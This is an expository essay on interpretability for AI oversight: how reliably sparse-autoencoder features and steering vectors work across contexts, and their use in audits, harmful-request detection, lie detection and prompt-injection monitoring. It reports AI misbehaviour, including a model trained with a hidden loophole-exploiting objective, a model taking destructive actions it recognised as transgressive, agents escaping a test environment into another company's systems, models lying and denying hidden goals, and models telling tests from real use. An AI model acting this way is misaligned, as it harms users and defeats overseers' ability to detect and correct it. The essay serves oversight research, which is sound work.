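Researchers first noticed this unreliability in steering vectors made without SAEs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 40 vectors, each made from a different set of multiple-choice questions by averaging the difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. The researchers added different amounts of each vector and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed. In several sets, steering pushed the model away from the target on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", although the training examples were balanced.

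Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions. An unreliable vector may therefore average over a behaviour that no single direction represents well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30% to 90% of its steering failures to prompts whose activations already pointed away from the steering direction. Steering's effect can also reverse within one conversation, as it did for Gemma after the chakra script.

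A dictionary feature might be expected to do better, since SAEs are supposed to separate concepts that a steering vector could mix together.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE trained on the activations after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For each feature, the procedure was:

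1. Take a prompt on which the feature is active, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the output scores.
2. Remove the feature from the reconstruction and record the scores again.
3. Subtract the first scores from the second. The result is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 prompts and compare the directions of the resulting vectors.

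Starting from the reconstruction in step 1 ensures that the SAE's own errors don't count as part of the feature's effect.

Hoang and colleagues compared directions by averaging the cosine between every pair of effects. A feature counted as having one consistent direction if its average was at least 0.80, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 37 degrees. The cosine does not depend on the size of each effect, so a context that only weakens the effect, like a gain change in V1, does not count against the feature. They checked the features that fell below 0.80 for looser patterns, such as effects that fall into a few clusters or vary along only a few dimensions.

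The study compared two groups of features. The first group is tied to stored facts. A search had selected these features because they could change which country the model assigns to a city without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. The second group is tied to operations, where the prompt determines the answer. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and copy the word that came next. In another, it had to apply made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin". A feature qualified for this group if it was active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, with a similar requirement for each family of prompts.

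| Group | Features | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No definable geometry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| Facts, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| Facts, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |
| Operations, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |

The rows for facts include only features with at least eight usable effects. The 239 operation features include duplicates, because a feature that qualified for two tasks counts twice.

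Few features in either group had effects in a single consistent direction: 0.2% of fact features and 1.3% of operation features. The groups differed mainly in how often the effects varied along only a few dimensions. This was true of 14% to 36% of fact features, depending on the SAE, but only about 1% of operation features.

Hoang and colleagues use copying to explain why operation features have scattered effects. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different output scores each time. The effects of fact features can vary too. Removing a feature for France might raise the score for "Japan" in one sentence and the score for "Spanish" in another.

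### What a scattered effect can hide

The apple and car example also shows that features can have a fixed function despite these counts. Suppose the strength of a copying feature is *a*, and later layers add *a* to the score of whichever word the model should copy. If *a* is 1, removing the feature lowers the score of "apple" by 1 in the first prompt and the score of "car" by 1 in the second. The cosine between these two effects is 0, even though the feature did the same job both times. Similarly, in the normalization model of V1, a neuron's firing varies while its role in the calculation stays fixed.

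To detect a constant function like this, a test has to track the correct answer as it changes from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues did this for whole sets of operation features by measuring the model's accuracy. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to certain words and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy on this task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 94% on average. Removing five ReLU features had a much smaller effect on copying, where accuracy fell to 96%, compared with 98% when control features were removed. These tests show that the sets matter for the tasks, but not what each feature contributes.

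A fact feature can also fail the cosine test because the test covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" by 1, and also raises or lowers 10,000 other scores by 0.02 each, at random for each prompt. The squared length of this effect is 1 + 10,000 × 0.0004 = 5, but only the part for "France" is shared between prompts. The average cosine is therefore about 1/5, far below the cutoff, even though the effect on "France" is the same in every prompt.

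The cutoff of 0.80 is also a choice, and a feature that scores 0.79 fails just as one that scores 0.1 does. More than half the features in the table had no definable geometry, meaning they fit none of the patterns. This is evidence against a single consistent direction, but not evidence that the features' effects are diffuse.

The result also comes from a single middle layer of one small model, and later layers might contain more features with a consistent effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features in early layers of Gemma 2 mostly reflect the input tokens, while features in late layers mostly promote particular output tokens. Features in the middle layers did little of either.

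### Predicting which features steer cleanly

If few features have consistent effects, it would help to know in advance which ones do. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, including passages on which the feature was inactive. If Δᵢ is the effect on the output scores in passage *i* and Δ̄ is the average effect over *n* passages, the feature's stability is

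S = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

A stability score S of 1 means that every effect points the same way. When the effects are similar in size, S is roughly the square root of the average cosine between pairs, so the cutoff of 0.80 that Hoang and colleagues used corresponds to an S of about 0.89.

Duan also measured side effects by counting how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output scores.

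The predictions used properties that one can calculate without steering the model. One was crowding, which measures how close a feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Another was the direct effect, which is how much the direction would change the output scores if it skipped all the later layers. Predictions that combined such properties had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 with measured stability, depending on the model.

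The best predictor varied by model. Crowding best predicted side effects in GPT-2 small, and the direct effect best predicted them in Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the length of the feature's encoder weights best predicted stability.

Duan then ranked features that had not been used to fit the predictions, and steered the model in new passages with those ranked clean or messy. This test used the absolute value of each cosine, so a feature that pushed in exactly opposite directions in different contexts would still count as stable.

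| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Side effects: predicted clean | Side effects: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The screening improved stability and reduced side effects in GPT-2 small, although the reduction in side effects was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia it improved only stability. In Llama it reduced side effects by about a quarter but made no significant difference to stability. In Gemma the features predicted to be clean had slightly fewer side effects, but Duan warns that this may partly reflect differences in how strongly the features affected the output.

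The differences between models are much larger than those between clean and messy features. With a stability of about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, even the features that looked cleanest in advance pushed the output in very different directions from one passage to the next. For Gemma 2 2B, this agrees with what Hoang and colleagues found by removing features. But the four models also had different kinds of SAE, so Duan's results cannot show whether larger models have less consistent features. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large, the properties still predicted the measurements, but the screening helped with stability instead of side effects.

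### Strength and the other features

A feature's effect can also change with the amount of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Boosting the feature moderately made the model talk like a contemplative philosopher, and doubling that boost removed the disclaimers completely.

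Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so damage to the model may explain part of this switch. The effect was clearer in Gemma 2 2B, where moderately suppressing one feature replaced disclaimers with coherent answers that used "we". A search of 50 features in Qwen3 found no other coherent switches.

A feature's effect also depends on which other features are present. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3 with nearly perpendicular directions, all related to philosophy, wonder or being an AI. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three produced recipes with placeholder words in place of ingredients. The combined intervention was almost twice as strong as each single one, so they also tried random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. A strict detector found placeholder text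 in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. The other two features can apparently compensate when one is missing, so the effect of removing a single feature may greatly understate what it does.

These results also complicate Duan's comparison between models. Duan added the same multiple of each direction everywhere, but activations differ greatly in length. In the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation length was about 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same addition was therefore probably much smaller relative to the activation in Gemma than in Llama.

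### Features that do what their labels suggest

Some features have effects that are easy to predict. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used only the weights of the model and the SAE to find features that should promote a group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met the criteria, with fewer in the middle layers. Liu and Deng then removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the score of the token most closely associated with each one. This change was larger than for a matched control feature in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so the experiment does not show whether the effect is the same in other contexts.

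Arad and colleagues used a similar idea to choose features for steering. They boosted each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the tokens it should promote became more likely. Boosting one feature that passed made Gemma write fluently about a girl with messy hair. Another feature was highly active on the word "primary" but failed the test, and boosting it strongly made Gemma repeat "school".

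On a standard steering benchmark, keeping only features that did well on the neutral prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activity best matches a behaviour are not necessarily the best for steering it.

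Evidence from outside language models is also encouraging. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a network that plans a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They boosted each feature by increasing amounts in the 64 recorded scenes where it was most active. The best feature for braking made the planned braking harder in all 64 of its scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. The best feature for moving the car sideways had a consistent effect in 95% of its scenes.

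This is an easier test than Hoang and colleagues' because braking is a single number, while a language model has a score for every token. Gagvani and colleagues also chose the best of 340 features using the same scenes in which they measured consistency. The results were less clear when they looked at more features. They edited camera images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, then checked whether features that became more active after an edit also increased braking when boosted. The direction agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17.

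A feature's ordinary activity was a somewhat better guide. Across features, how closely a feature's activity followed braking in unedited scenes correlated at 0.43 with how much boosting it changed braking. The correlation was 0.69 for sideways movement but −0.29 for the curvature of the path, so boosting a feature that was usually active on curved paths tended, if anything, to straighten the path. All these tests used recorded scenes, so changing the car's path could not affect later camera images.

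The best braking feature also belongs to a group of features that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight and braking slightly less than average. Someone who labelled the feature from those scenes might reasonably call it "fast, straight driving" and would not expect it to slow the car down.

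## Can feature dictionaries still be used for oversight?

An overseer could use a feature dictionary to find leads during an audit, to monitor live conversations or to steer a model away from bad behaviour. In an audit, a label only has to suggest something worth checking, so little about the feature needs to stay constant across contexts. A monitor raises alarms before anyone has looked at the conversation, so the information a feature carries has to stay roughly the same across contexts. Steering requires the feature's effect on the model to be stable, and that effect can vary even if the information the feature carries is reliable.

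### Finding leads in an audit

In 2025 Anthropic staged an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes the exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of tools for reading the model's internal activity. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model messages did not.

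The comparison doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed, because the teams also differed in whether they could read the training data. Sam Marks, who worked on the audit, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs.

An audit can be useful even when many feature labels are wrong. If auditors use a dictionary to identify 20 possible problems with a model and only two are real, they waste some time on the other 18 but still find the two. They can't conclude much from finding no possible problems, though, because a feature may have been inactive due to absorption or because the audit never included the context that activates it.

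Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers want a list of concepts they had not thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods usually do better. For example, in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were comparing harmful requests with harmless ones when they noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two sets well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods found accidental patterns of this kind about as well.

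Anthropic has since made features part of its checks on new models, which it describes in reports called system cards. In early 2026 it used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it also carried out large-scale monitoring of internal activations in transcripts from the model's training. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE for that model took its input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, to identify the features that mattered for a given action.

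Some conclusions in the system cards treat internal readings as more than leads to investigate. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic concluded from its internal analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. That conclusion depends on what the internal readings mean as well as on when they occur. Peiris (2026) raises this problem for Mythos Preview in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. A "guilt" reading might reflect something that works like an emotion in the model, or only the kind of situation in which people usually feel guilty. Peiris also points out that Anthropic did not report results from its two main tools, emotion directions and SAE features, together for the most important episodes.

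### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team mainly wanted to detect prompts in which a user sought help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some test prompts contained phrasing meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Others kept the harmful text but made the request harmless, for example by asking only for synonyms of its key words.

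A linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single dictionary feature fit even the training prompts well. Classifiers that used about 20 features fit the training prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The model's activations carried the information in all these settings, and a probe could detect it along a fixed direction, so context was not the main problem. Part of the loss came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. They also suggest that the dictionary may lack some of the concepts that make up harmful intent, or that harmful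 intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Marks objected that the experiment was not a fair test of SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a classifier restricted to a few understandable concepts may not generalise better than one that can use everything. Neel Nanda, from the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the reason. For monitoring, Nanda's argument seems stronger, because an overseer who can train a good linear probe has no reason to use a worse classifier just for its readable labels.

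### Detecting lies

Probes can also fail when the context changes. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors with transcripts from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies by open language models. Their probes were small neural networks trained on one kind of lie. In these lies, a system prompt told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probes received the question, the reply and the model's internal activity during the reply, but not the system prompt.

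The AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. It was close to chance for lies in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions (0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.47 for a Mistral model). Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data kept improving the results for familiar kinds of lie but tended to worsen them for new kinds.

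Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which the model's activity can reflect even though the probes never receive the system prompt. In Llama, the probes' performance fell least on a kind of lie for which the system prompt could also include an instruction to deceive. This failure is due to context and resembles Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, in which a probe learned something that correlated with the truth only in the training examples.

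More varied training data can help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that read several layers at once. They tested the probes on two models with different hidden goals. Both models denied having a goal that only one of them had, so nobody could tell which was lying by reading the transcripts. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

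Neither study tested dictionary features, but a monitor built on them would have the same problem. For example, a feature labelled "deception" based on texts about instructed lies could miss other lies.

### False alarms in long conversations

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that their probes gave false alarms in long episodes unless the researchers asked the model a specific question about what it had done. When harmful conversations are rare, a small rise in false alarms can make a monitor almost useless. The table shows an invented example with 100,000 conversations of each kind, in which one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones.

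| | Short chats | Long role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 0.9% |

If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking takes about 36 hours for the short chats and about 336 hours for the role-plays, and finds 90 harmful conversations in each set. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

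A change like this is easy to miss in the AUROC. Suppose the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width. The rates in the table then correspond to an AUROC of 0.995 for short chats and 0.965 for role-plays. Both look excellent, and someone who saw only those numbers would probably not expect ten times as many false alarms.

The overseer could raise the threshold for role-plays until the false-alarm rate was back to 1%. This would restore the original performance if role-play had raised the scores of harmful and harmless conversations equally. If it had raised only the harmless scores, as in the table, the monitor would catch only about 59% of the harmful role-plays, because the scores would separate the two groups less well. Raising the threshold would not help at all when a reading flips, as Gemma's factuality readings did in the chakra conversation.

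### Steering a model away from a behaviour

Steering is the most demanding use because removing a feature often affects the output differently across prompts. But many steering failures have a simpler cause: the chosen feature never had a special role in the behaviour. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three language models from revealing personal data. They trained the models on invented medical records containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each kind of data and each of three layers, they then looked for the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised data. They suppressed a feature by subtracting twice its contribution from the activation.

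Lee and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data. In 17, the probability of the data fell enough to look like a success. Only one combination passed when they also required the effect to be at least five times that of a random direction of the same size, and the data to fall far enough in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 20 features drawn at random from the same dictionary all reduced the probability more than the feature chosen for names did. Any large enough push can make a memorised name less likely by disrupting the model.

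The one success was a feature for names in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It worked with all nine prompt formats tested, including one in Korean and one in JSON. Suppressing it changed the model's accuracy on general knowledge and medical questions by at most one percentage point, whereas two of the failed interventions reduced accuracy by 12 to 34 points. A feature can therefore have a specific effect across several contexts, but most features that look promising on a single measure do not.

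### Would a random dictionary do as well?

A good label score is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

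Nobody knows the true features in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In one restricted version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine with the random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a single feature had to detect a concept, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. When the researchers used features to edit facts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

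The second version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point **r** can be written as 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**. Because **u** is free to vary during training, 36% of the squared length can be learned. With completely random directions, the SAEs did clearly worse in two of the tests. They reconstructed 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts. But they still detected concepts with a single feature about as well as ordinary SAEs did. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

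Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs themselves. The results are unrelated to context, so testing labels in more contexts would not fix a dictionary that missed most of the model's features. An overseer can still use a partly arbitrary feature, as long as someone has directly measured how well it works as a monitor or what effect it has in steering.

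### Features with learned timescales

Some monitoring failures occur because a standard SAE treats each token separately. Luo and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 with the Persistent SAE, which gives every feature a memory. If aₜ is the feature's activity on token *t*, its state is

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The SAE rebuilds the model's activation from these states. Training sets a separate λ for each feature, from 0 to 0.999. A feature with λ near 0 depends almost entirely on the current token, while one with a high λ changes slowly. A feature gets a high λ if carrying its state forward helps the SAE rebuild later activations, so the researchers don't decide in advance which features should be slow.

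Most features were fast, responding to things such as the word "white" or a piece of computer code. The slowest 1% tended to follow the topic of a whole passage, such as cosmology or an ethnic conflict.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. The researchers ran transcripts of agents doing banking, travel and office tasks through a separate model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe at the last token of the outside text to detect whether that text contained an injection, then applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining. All the attacks in the transcripts had failed, so the probe could not rely on the effects of a successful attack, such as a suspicious bank transfer.

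Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signals at the end of the outside text, but these fell towards chance further on. The slow features gave a weaker signal at the start but a clearer one than the others at long distances. The team also tested whether the features could change Gemma's answer when it was asked if the transcript should be flagged. They added a direction built from each set of features to Gemma's activation at the end of the question. The direction from the slow features made "yes" more likely at every distance, while the directions from standard SAEs had small or opposite effects.

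The features' own memory probably explains only a little of a signal that lasts for 350 tokens. The slowest feature that Luo and colleagues give as an example for Gemma 2 2B has a λ of 0.918. Without new activity, its state halves about every eight tokens, and only 1.4% is left after 50. Most of the signal must then come from features becoming active again because the language model itself still carries the information. Luo and colleagues think that both sources contribute.

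Slow features, which keep their information longest, are also harder to label. In Gemma, their labels scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast features. The monitor was a separate model, so the experiment does not show whether the agents themselves used the information.

### Testing a label in context

Physiologists discovered surround suppression by keeping the grating in the receptive field fixed and changing what lay around it. Researchers can test a dictionary feature the same way, by keeping a passage of text fixed and changing the conversation around it. The DeepMind team did this when they put harmful text inside harmless instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you answer accurately?" to existing chats, followed by "Yes" or "No", so the same word was honest after some chats and a lie after others.

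The right result depends on the label. A feature labelled "mentions of fraud" should stay active when a request for help with fraud becomes a request to count the words in that text. A feature labelled "the user wants help with fraud" should become inactive. A full test could go like this:

1. Write down what the feature is supposed to indicate, and whether the plan is to monitor with it, steer with it or both.
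2. Collect passages that contain the concept and similar ones that do not.
3. Put every passage in many surroundings, such as a single message, a news report, a short story and the end of a long role-play. Include some surroundings that should change the reading and some that should not.
4. Choose a threshold using some of the surroundings, then measure missed cases and false alarms separately in the others.
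5. If the plan is to steer, remove or boost the feature in the same surroundings, and compare the effect with those of random directions and of other features in the dictionary.
6. Add the results to the label, including the surroundings that nobody has tested.

With 100 passages and 20 surroundings, this takes 2,000 runs of the model. The label could then come with a record like this invented one for a feature called "threats of violence":

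| Surroundings | Threats caught | False alarms | Effect of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 90% | 1% | Fewer threats |
| Long role-play | 90% | 10% | No consistent effect |
| Languages other than English | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

An auditor could use this feature anywhere. Monitoring teams should use it only for single messages unless they can tolerate many false alarms, and nobody should rely on it to steer a role-play.

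A record like this also lets researchers prove a label wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of a model's internal activity should be specific enough to test and should predict what happens in new cases. They cite a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified in chats but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The label "refusal, tested only in chats" would have given readers no reason to expect the feature to work elsewhere.

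### Advantages over the neuroscientist

Unlike a physiologist, an overseer with full access to a model can read every activation, so one run records every feature in the dictionary at once. The overseer can also replay any conversation exactly, or replay it with a single sentence removed to find out whether that sentence caused an alarm. Neuroscientists build digital twins to run experiments like these and then have to check the results in animals, whereas an overseer can experiment on the model itself. The model's weights also don't change between sessions, while the weakly responding neurons in Ranson's mice changed a lot in two weeks. Amodei recommends interpretability research to neuroscientists because data is easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

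There are still too many contexts to test them all. If conversations differed in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether they were fictional or in English, there would be more than a million combinations. A test may also be an unusual context. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. A feature that works well in tests could therefore behave differently in real use, so the surroundings in step 3 should include real conversations wherever privacy allows.

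Outside overseers often have much less access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices, and could not query the main model involved.

Even partial access to a model's activations would help a lot, at least with familiar kinds of lie. In the lie-detection tests, probes given 3,000 transcripts but no activations reached an AUROC of 0.90. Probes given only 100 transcripts and the activations from a single layer near the output reached 0.92, and adding more layers made little difference for most of the models.
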